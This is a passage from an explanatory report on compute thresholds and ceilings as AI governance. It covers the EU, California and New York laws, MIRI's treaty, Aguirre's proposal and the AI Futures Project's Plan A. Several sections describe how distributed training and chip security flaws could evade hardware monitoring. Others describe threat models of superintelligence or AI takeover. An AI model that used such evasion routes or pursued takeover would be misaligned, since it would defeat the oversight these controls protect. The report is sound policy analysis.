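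Two states have since adopted the same threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

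| Law | Line (operations) | Status in December 2026 | Main duties above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked January 2025 | Report training plans, test results and security measures |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety information, report incidents |
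| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect January 2027 | Publish safety information, report incidents |

A developer that accepts these duties may train as large a model as it can afford. The Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a model from the European market because of what an investigation found, but not because of the number of FLOP alone.

The laws largely rely on developers' own reports. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study written for the Commission, proposes several checks. Developers could report estimates from both methods, so that a mismatch would stand out. Regulators could keep a list of large computing clusters, protect whistleblowers, and investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. Cloud companies could verify who rents large amounts of computing power, as banks verify their customers. This last check is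 a form of surveillance, but it applies to the few customers who rent thousands of chips and doesn't require anyone to read chatbot conversations.

### How well compute predicts ability

Training compute predicts very well how often a language model will guess the next token correctly. In a 2020 paper that the Commission's guidelines cite, Kaplan and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in compute lowered a model's prediction error by roughly a tenth, and the pattern held over many orders of magnitude.

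Regulators are concerned with what a model can do, and specific abilities follow compute less smoothly than token prediction does. Pistillo and colleagues cite GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, whose smaller versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication. Performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from the scoring, because counting only exact answers as correct hides gradual improvement. They may be right, but regulators still have reason to worry about such jumps, because a recipe for a pathogen or an attack on a cipher also has to be exactly right to work.

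Compute is a fairly good guide to capability among models of the same age and type that differ greatly in size, but a poor one across developers and years. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Five months later, DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3 outperformed it on most of the tests DeepSeek ran, with less than a tenth of the training compute. Llama 3.1 405B is nevertheless the only one of the two above the EU's compute threshold.

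Outsiders can make this comparison because both developers published the necessary figures, but many other developers do not. Erben and colleagues looked at the developers of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and found that only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training.

### What weakens the link

The most persistent reason compute thresholds lose their meaning is algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same ability with less training compute. It includes better ways to arrange the network, choose the data and adjust the parameters. A ceiling would not necessarily stop this progress, because researchers can test many ideas on small models. Under the EU's accounting, they could even run large experiments without adding to a model's compute total if they carried over only the lessons.

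Developers can also improve a model after its main training run by fine-tuning it on worked examples, teaching it to use a search engine or a calculator, or finding better ways to prompt it. Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which many such techniques improved a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. The EU counts the compute used for fine-tuning toward its threshold, but it has no way to count a better prompt that a customer invents a year later.

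Longer reasoning at inference has a similar effect. A model can work on a hard problem for an hour instead of a second, or try it many times and keep the best answer. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in one attempt out of ten, and the user can test each result automatically. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. The user gets fairly reliable results from an unreliable model without any more training compute. A ceiling on training would not prevent this for anyone who could pay for the extra computing, so it would restrain a wealthy government less than a lone attacker.

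The third cause is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger model's outputs. The 400-billion-parameter model above, used as the teacher, needs about two operations per parameter to produce a token, so generating one trillion tokens takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a 40-billion-parameter student on these and nine trillion other tokens takes another 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 3.2 × 10^24, less than a third of the EU's threshold. The 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher does not count, because the European Commission lets developers leave out the compute that trained a model used for distillation.

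A law can try to close this gap. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Such a rule is hard to enforce when a developer secretly collects the frontier model's outputs. Anthropic detected the distillation it attributes to Alibaba by monitoring its own customers. A society may therefore still need some monitoring to keep distillation from undermining a ceiling.

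### The arithmetic of decay

If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of r each year, then the compute needed after t years is the original amount divided by r^t. The time it takes to fall a hundredfold, from 10^26 FLOP to 10^24, is

t = log(100) / log(r).

At a threefold fall per year this is 2 / 0.477, or about 4.2 years. At tenfold it is two years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | From 10^26 to 10^25 | From 10^26 to 10^24 | Compute needed after five years |
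|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10^24 |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 4 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years | 10^21 |

The first row follows from research cited by Pistillo and colleagues, which found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. That estimate dates from about 2024, before AI systems did much of the research themselves. Progress may have sped up since then, so the faster rows are worth taking seriously, but the tenfold figure is assumed rather than measured. The rate also describes general performance, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall more quickly or more slowly.

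The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The figure often comes up in this context, but it does not belong in the formula above, which counts FLOP. It measures the fall in price, which depends on hardware and on the cost of running models as well as on training methods.

The fall from 10^26 to 10^24 matters because few organizations could manage a 10^26 run, while a great many companies, universities and criminal groups could pay for a 10^24 run. On the Commission's assumptions about the H100, a 10^26 run would occupy 100,000 chips for about 23 days and cost $112 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. A 10^24 run would need 1,000 chips for the same time and cost about $1.1 million.

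Thresholds also lose their meaning as training compute grows. Erben and colleagues report that the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2018 to 2024. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about a year and a half, so many ordinary models soon exceed a threshold set near the frontier. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

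The two kinds of decay call for opposite corrections. A regulator who wants to examine the few most advanced models should raise the threshold as the frontier moves, while one who wants to catch every model with a given dangerous ability should lower it as methods improve. Erben and colleagues favor the first goal and recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26, reviewing it twice a year and using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. France and Germany also pushed for a higher threshold, to spare local companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*.

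### The supercomputer precedent

During and after the Cold War, the American government restricted exports of powerful computers, which help with nuclear weapons design and codebreaking. It measured their performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like FLOP/s, MTOPS measures a machine's speed, not the total number of operations in a training run, which is measured in FLOP.

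In the early 1990s, US export rules classed a computer as a supercomputer if it exceeded 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The government raised the figure to 1,500 in 1994. From 1996 it set different limits for different groups of countries, with a limit of 2,000 for military buyers in a group that included China and Russia. Ordinary computers kept exceeding the limits. In 1999 an Apple desktop was fast enough to fall under the export rules, and Apple advertised it with a film of tanks surrounding it. The limit for the group that included China and Russia rose to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in early 2002. It had increased 95-fold in six years, slightly more than doubling every year.

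Raising the limit did not fix the problems with the measure. In a December 2000 report, the General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress, called the control system "ineffective" and pointed out that a buyer could exceed the limit by linking many uncontrolled computers together. In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with the weighted teraflop, which gave the specialized processors typical of some supercomputers three times the weight of ordinary ones. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops. The government had to raise that too, and by 2014 it was 8.

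The export limits did gain time, since a buyer who could not get a fast machine in 1996 had to wait or work around the rule. They also show how slow revision can be even when everyone sees the need. A 1997 law required the president to give Congress 180 days' notice before raising the limit for the countries of most concern, and Congress later shortened the period to 60 days.

Export officials raised their threshold because machines above it had become too common to control, and computer makers welcomed the increase. To keep a dangerous ability out of reach, officials setting an AI ceiling would instead have to lower it every year, against the wishes of the same industry.

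### Whether a good filter makes a good ceiling

Pistillo and colleagues make a strong case for using compute thresholds as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. Outsiders can check the figure afterward from hardware records, while testers may disagree about what a model can do. Large runs are also expensive, so the duties fall mainly on well-funded companies. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have added a cost test for this reason, covering only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million.

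Some of this also applies to a capability ceiling. A rule that forbids training has to apply before training starts, so it matters even more that the measure is available in advance and that inspectors can verify it.

Mistakes are harder to tolerate when a compute threshold serves as a ceiling rather than a filter. A developer whose harmless model is caught by a filter can still sell it after testing and reporting, but a ceiling stops the model from being built, so nobody can show that it would have been harmless. If a filter misses a small but dangerous model, the European Commission can still designate it after seeing what it does, whereas a pure compute ceiling would leave it legal. Regulators could add a second rule based on what models can do, but that would be a ceiling on capability, with its own testing problems.

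A ban would also give companies more reason to evade the threshold than a reporting requirement does. Few would redesign a model just to avoid writing a safety report, but a company forbidden to train a larger model would have strong reason to use distillation, spend more on inference or argue about what counts as a training run. The 30 percent margin of error, which hardly matters when the consequence is paperwork, would be worth a great deal of money under a ban.

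One possible fix is to define the limit in "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods as economists adjust prices for inflation. If methods improved threefold a year, 10^24 FLOP in early 2031 would count as about 10^26 FLOP in late 2026. But as Pistillo and colleagues note, there is no agreed way to calculate the adjustment, and it depends on which test of ability one chooses. A company facing a ban would therefore always have grounds to contest the adjustment.

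Even perfect adjustments to the limit would change who is inspected. A limit of 10^26 FLOP concerns the owners of very large data centers. At 10^24, inspectors have to account for every cluster of 1,000 chips, and for smaller clusters that could do the same work over several months. A ceiling was attractive mainly because it could leave ordinary people alone, and each reduction brings inspections closer to them.

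## A fixed worldwide ceiling on training compute

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, would turn a compute threshold into a ceiling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the treaty's full text and a commentary on each article.

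Their main worry is artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They want to stop anyone from building it because they think developers are not on track to learn how to control such a system first. Misuse worries them less, but they note that a halt would also reduce it, and that people could support a halt for that reason alone.

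Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the US and China both stopped but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The treaty therefore puts those two countries at the head of a coalition that aims to include almost every state.

### What the treaty would forbid

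The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A developer that wants to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first submit its code and data, and inspectors from the US and China must both approve the run in writing. The coalition's technical staff can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission. The technical staff can make exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars, and some exempted runs could exceed 10^24 FLOP.

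Many models are already above the ceiling. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues estimate that there were between 50 and 100 such models in mid-2025. People could keep using them, partly because nobody can recall an open-weight model. To stop developers from improving them much, the treaty limits further training of any existing model to 10^23 FLOP.

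The authors cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for a limit below the current maximum. That treaty made the US and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. The authors' own treaty is less strict in this respect because it doesn't require anyone to delete a model.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs either, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives this as the main reason for caution. The paper sets its threshold below the level at which models were expected to be dangerous in 2025, leaving some room for methods to improve.

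The treaty enforces the ceiling by controlling hardware, because software is "considerably harder to monitor and regulate than nukes" (MIRI's *Summary*, 2026). It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or one network, or with chips that have more memory than 16 H100s, must keep them in a facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Owners keep their chips, though some would have to move a small cluster into a larger data center and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

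### Why the limit is sixteen chips

At the speed assumed earlier, about half of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, sixteen H100s manage

16 × (5 × 10^14) = 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

To reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, they need

10^22 / (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks.

The ceiling is a hundred times higher, so they would take about four years to reach it. Scher and colleagues give times half as long, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume developers use less precise numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast.

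The same arithmetic shows how urgently inspectors need to find clusters of each size. On the authors' faster assumption, the deadlines in their plan roughly match the time in which a cluster could reach the ceiling:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When authorities should have found such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
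| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

The cluster limit does little to enforce the lower threshold, because someone with 16 unmonitored chips can pass 10^22 FLOP in a week or two without telling anyone. It does make the upper threshold impractical to reach, as long as dangerous models still need something like 10^24 FLOP and nobody can combine many small clusters into a large one.

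### Training spread over many sites

The second condition is already in doubt. In ordinary training, chips exchange corrections constantly, which requires very fast connections and is one reason developers put thousands of chips in one building. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model and the sites combine their results only occasionally, so much slower connections are enough.

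Large companies already train some frontier models across several data centers, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Those data centers are big and easy to find. Training over the ordinary internet is harder for inspectors to deal with, and it has grown quickly. By 2025, startups had trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the largest published run is now Covenant-72B, which has about 72 billion parameters and used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is nearly half the treaty's ceiling and 48 times the level at which monitoring begins.

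Rahman, who also works at MIRI, built a computer model of distributed training and used it to test the treaty. Rahman found that a limit on cluster size cannot by itself stop a well-funded developer from exceeding the ceiling. The exact figures are uncertain because Rahman extrapolated from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies. Distributing a run wastes computing power and raises the run's cost.

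Rahman recommends a chip registry, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and a limit on a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Scher and colleagues have added the memory limit to their text. Whistleblowers matter more when an operation is spread over hundreds of sites, because each site needs people to install and repair the equipment, and any of them might talk. Rahman expects this to work well against private developers and poorly against governments.

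*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes one critic, a writer named Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take total control of the world's computing infrastructure. The same paper warns that inspectors could lose the ability to detect large training runs within a decade. Mueller's argument is overstated for now, because even a training run spread across many sites would need many specialized chips at this scale, and someone has to buy them. But if those chips became ordinary household goods, enforcing the ceiling would require the kind of control Mueller describes.

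### How inspectors would check

Inspectors would first find existing chips. Owners would have to report them, and authorities would compare the reports with chipmakers' sales records. Satellites can detect a data center with more than 10,000 H100s by its electrical substation and its heat. The authors are unsure how easy the search would be at 1,000 chips, and they expect it to be quite difficult below 100. Sales records also miss smuggled chips, and the authors estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The treaty gives states 120 days to declare every covered cluster, but the authors' own plan allows two years to find the smallest ones.

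New chips are easier to track. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to the data center, and countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy any. However, China is developing its own supply chain.

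The inspectors then have to tell whether a data center is training a new model or running an old one. The operator declares what its chips are doing, and inspectors check this with cameras, power measurements and reruns of some of the declared work. They can also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data in training than in inference, so a data center with slow connections can answer users' requests but cannot easily train a large model. Distributed training weakens this limit too, because it reduces how much data chips need to exchange. If inspectors cannot be confident about what the chips are doing, the operator has to turn them off.

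To find secret projects, the treaty relies on whistleblowers and inspectors. It protects whistleblowers from retaliation, cancels any contract that would silence them and offers their families asylum. A country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, the coalition's Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members are the US and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, leaving the other to rely on its spies and satellites, which both countries are expected to use under the treaty anyway.

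### How ready the tools are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, called layers because each could catch violations that another misses.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a record of its own activity | Unsolved technical problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
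| Network taps | Devices intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters estimate total computing, and inspectors repeat some declared work to see whether it adds up | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people take part and how loyal they are |
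| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Adversarial, and hard for other countries to verify |

States could start using the last three soon. Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to be able to get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. Their survey covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, a much easier target than the treaty's clusters of 17 chips.

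*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, similarly concludes that states could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. One is that distributed training will work almost as well as training in one place, so the estimate takes account of small data centers.

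Five years is a long wait if methods keep improving. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^21 FLOP by then, which is below the treaty's monitoring threshold.

### Who is watched

Most of the burden falls on companies and specialists:

| Who | What the treaty asks of them |
|---|---|
| Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Declare the chips, keep them in a monitored facility and admit inspectors |
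| Chipmakers and their suppliers | Accept monitoring of production, sales and transfers |
| Developers who train with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Submit code and data, and wait for approval |
| Researchers in or near restricted fields | Give interviews and accept checks on where they work |
| Owners of a few gaming computers | Nothing |
| People who use existing AI systems | Nothing directly |

Users appear in the last row because the treaty requires inspectors to determine whether a data center is training a model, which they can often do without knowing what users typed. Whether users' conversations stay private in practice depends on how inspectors carry out the checks.

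The number of researchers states would need to watch depends on whom they include. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. States could also watch the hardware industry, but Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring the relevant companies rather than their roughly one million employees.

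### The ban on AI research

The treaty provides for monitoring researchers because a ceiling on compute does not stop methods from improving. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, so the size of cluster inspectors must look for falls at the same rate. If the right limit is 16 chips now, it would be about five after one year and one after two and a half years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

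Progress may also be faster than that. In December 2025 MIRI's governance team argued that the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability might fall 60-fold each year. A single discovery can also cause a sudden jump. The team cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

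The treaty therefore restricts research into better ways to train general AI, distributed training that would escape monitoring, and better AI chips and chip manufacturing. An international office sorts this work into "controlled" research, which states must monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody may carry out, fund, teach or publish. Each country sets up an agency that stays in touch with researchers in related fields and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials can interview researchers and place auditors inside organizations that used to do AI research.

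This makes the ceiling partly circular. A society that adopted it because it could not maintain a narrow ban on knowledge would then have to suppress other knowledge, about how to build AI. The paper cites the same precedent as Bostrom, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

The paper gives several reasons to think this research ban would be easier to maintain. Relatively few people can do the research, probably thousands or tens of thousands. The ban leaves out work on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate models. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so governments could achieve a lot just by ending funding and publication. Inspectors would also have a way to catch violations. Anyone who trains with more than 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

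It also helps their case that someone who learns a better way to train AI still needs chips, which inspectors can look for, whereas someone who learns how to make a pathogen spread more easily may need only a modest laboratory to use that knowledge. The research ban can also be useful even if it is imperfect. After corresponding with the treaty's drafters, Rahman assumed that methods would still improve by 50 percent a year under the treaty. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would take almost seven years to shrink to one. That is a large improvement on two and a half years, but the drafters want a halt that could last for decades.

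There are serious objections to the ban, and the paper proposing it raises some of them. It calls restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and acknowledges that much of the relevant expertise is already spread across private companies, and that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI unnoticed. The legal basis is also uncertain in the US. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy violates freedom of speech. Export rules on cryptography, which the paper cites as another precedent, did not stop strong encryption from spreading abroad in the 1990s.

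The exemption for applications would also be hard to apply. A chemist who finds a more efficient way to train a model of drug molecules may have found a more efficient way to train any model. The office that decides what is exempt would have to either allow such results to be released or restrict much useful science.

The biggest difficulty is that AI systems can do research themselves. The treaty allows existing models to stay in use, and in August 2025 its authors judged that these did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute much to the development of superintelligence. Models have since solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics, so it is no longer safe to assume they could not find a better training method. If they can, the research ban has the same weakness as the narrow ban that the ceiling was meant to replace.

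Scher and colleagues write that once AI can substantially automate AI development, governments must control inference as well as training, and that this "would require more invasive measures". A country that adopted the ceiling to avoid monitoring users would then have to monitor them for signs of AI research. The treaty depends on stopping before models reach that point, which may no longer be possible by December 2026. Governments could lower the ceiling, but that would not affect the models people already have.

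### What the authors concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would give up the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would lose its lead in the technology, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also acknowledge that inspectors could leak commercial or military secrets, and that a government could abuse the power to centralize AI hardware and track researchers. But they argue that superintelligence would be worse, since between one and ten people might control it.

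The treaty could also lead to armed conflict. If sanctions and diplomacy fail, the treaty allows members to sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of any country that they credibly believe is trying to build superintelligence, including countries that never signed. The authors cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent. They see force as a last resort but think the treaty will not deter anyone without it. Members that want to leave must give a year's notice and surrender or disable their large clusters first.

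They acknowledge that no government is ready to sign such a treaty and propose building up to it in stages, starting with hotlines and information exchanges between the US and China.

### Aguirre's much higher limits

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, another American nonprofit, thinks a worldwide cap could be far less intrusive. Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes a limit of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute that goes into any model's output, a thousand times the MIRI ceiling. It would also cap a model's running speed at 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would have to report computing above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s.

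A model that stays within the training cap could still be dangerous, because it could do years of human research in a few days if its owner ran it on enough chips. The second limit, on speed, slows this down without requiring anyone to know what the model is working on.

Aguirre expects readers to think that a global cap would need "intrusive, privacy-shattering surveillance", and he denies it. So few companies make advanced chips that, in his view, governments would need the cooperation of only a handful of them. The chips themselves would do much of the enforcement:

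- A chip could prove its location by answering a coded message. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby.
- It could refuse to connect to any chip that is not on an approved list, which would limit the size of clusters.
- It could stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a license.

Officials would see measurements of how much computing took place, without access to the data or the models.

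Aguirre is probably too optimistic about the hardware. He writes that the relevant chips already have what a first version of his system needs. Scher and colleagues think that current chips probably have security flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring, and that a version good enough to deter a competent government is two to five years away. They therefore insist on having inspectors on site. Aguirre's system looks more workable against companies, which depend on their suppliers and have more to lose in court, than against a state that can take a chip apart.

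Aguirre can also do without more surveillance because his cap is high. A limit of 10^27 FLOP was above every model in existence when he wrote, so only the largest companies would have had to worry about it. But it would also allow many dangerous capabilities. Aguirre accepts that unless a compute limit is quite low, it is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society, so he combines his cap with licenses and with strict legal liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous. The cap is mainly meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence, and would do much less to keep an AI system from working out how to break a cipher or alter a virus.

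Aguirre's proposal also doesn't ban research. This avoids the circularity of the MIRI treaty but would make the compute limit obsolete sooner. He notes that the compute needed for a given result in image recognition has fallen 2.5-fold a year, and that a compute limit would not be useful for very long if the most capable systems followed the same pattern. At that rate, what takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about seven and a half years. Cheaper hardware would also bring smaller and smaller clusters under the rules, perhaps even single chips. Aguirre expects privacy objections whatever guarantees governments offer, and he concedes that, within a country, the system would look a lot like "a nationalization of computation".

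## A ceiling that rises over time, and whether enforcing it exposes users

The MIRI treaty and Aguirre's proposal both set a limit that is meant to stay fixed. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, would raise the limit gradually. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had one ending in which AI took over and another in which a few people did. Its sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes year by year what the group thinks governments should do to avoid both outcomes. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the US and China, and the plan delays it to 2040.

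### How the ceiling would rise

In the story, the US government realizes in the late 2020s that it cannot slow AI down alone, because China would carry on. The US proposes joint rules, and China accepts, partly because it is behind and would welcome an enforced tie. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both want to cheat.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write the plan, explains the method in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would take joint control of new chips at the factory, trace existing chips through sales records, and move them to licensed data centers that each side's auditors can inspect. The authors estimate that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips.

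The rules listed in Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) fall mostly on companies. Chip factories, the companies that buy the chips and the data centers that house them must register and accept inspections. Buyers need permission to resell. A data center that trains models must publish basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, and be able to prove that it runs the code it claims to run. Eventually the chips would carry software that lets either Washington or Beijing stop them.

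From the early 2030s, the two governments raise the permitted capability level at the same rate. Existing companies keep training models, and people everywhere can use them. In the mid-2030s the governments pause when models are about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and researchers use those models to work out how to make stronger ones safe. Superintelligence follows in 2040, although Alexander would wait until 2100 if the safety work took that long.

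Alexander gives several reasons for not going more slowly. Arms agreements tend to collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that hid the remaining 1.5 percent of chips could use them to train a military AI, and the authors calculate that this might give it a decisive advantage after a little over a decade. Better chips and training methods would also eventually let a university train a dangerous AI, and preventing that might take authoritarian measures. The ceiling is therefore meant to hold for a decade or two.

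According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan also prohibits companies from using AI to automate AI research so fast that progress gets out of control. The AI Futures Project would require researchers to publish better training methods, which MIRI would forbid. Outsiders could then judge whether a method is dangerous, and lagging companies could catch up, so no single company could pull far ahead.

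A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks this is backwards, because someone may publish a method so efficient that a dangerous model could run on modest hardware. Kokotajlo answered that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. He is open to stricter rules if politicians want them and somebody can limit the damage.

The plan does not settle who decides how fast the ceiling rises. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning while people use them. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators do not. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that countries sign agreements to replace such contests with a procedure.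 Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to impose, and that he would welcome a better proposal.

Without a procedure, a dispute is more likely to end the deal, and by then there would be far more chips than today. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that the race after such a collapse would be much faster and more dangerous than if the deal had never existed. The plan's safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can cripple the other's chips but would lose its own by doing so. The Forethought critic doubts that this would deter anyone reliably, because experts would disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous, whereas radar can show that a missile is in the air. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the plan's authors judges that a breakdown is a bigger risk than a secret project.

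Even if the deal holds, a rising ceiling does not keep dangerous knowledge out of reach for long. A model that matches the best human scientists can presumably match the best virologists, and by the mid-2030s the plan has at least millions of copies at work. Alexander acknowledges that someone could turn the technology behind a cancer cure into a biological weapon. To guard against this, the plan would confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all parties watch closely. It also calls for publicly released models to be bad at AI research. Plan A therefore needs use monitoring as well as a ceiling.

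### Phones, laptops and open-weight models

People who own ordinary computers would notice little. Alexander reports that, by the plan's estimate, training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. He argues that even the Chinese government could not do that secretly. The largest successful training run spread across scattered sites has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips rather than consumer hardware.

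If production of phones and laptops were heading for about twice its current level, the plan would have governments limit sales through tradable permits, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so they cannot train AI. At present growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s. Buyers might pay more for a laptop, but they would not need a license.

The estimate will become outdated, just as a compute threshold would. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, then after three years matching today's frontier would take only 0.2 to 0.4 percent of today's devices. The plan's limits on research are supposed to slow this decline, so the safety of leaving laptops alone depends on how well those limits work.

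People who run AI on their own machines would lose more. After 2030, the US and China would stop companies from training new open-weight models. Anyone could keep the old ones, and nobody would search computers for them. Alexander calls the ban a real loss of freedom but suspects it might not change much. Recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and if the price reaches $10 billion by 2030, few companies will want to give the models away. Because companies would have to publish their research, others with enough chips could build comparable models. The authors expect that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power.

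Competition of that kind protects customers from a monopoly, but it does not help a hospital that wants to keep patient records inside its own building and cannot train its own model. The critic argues that open models also protect people who never use them, as strong encryption does, because if many ordinary people use private AI, the government cannot treat its use as a sign of guilt, and anyone who comes to fear the government can switch to it.

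Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban. Another commenter objected that terrorists would then use open models to engineer pandemics. One of the plan's authors agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but hoped that defenses built in the early 2030s would prevent the worst outcomes.

### How much AI use could stay private

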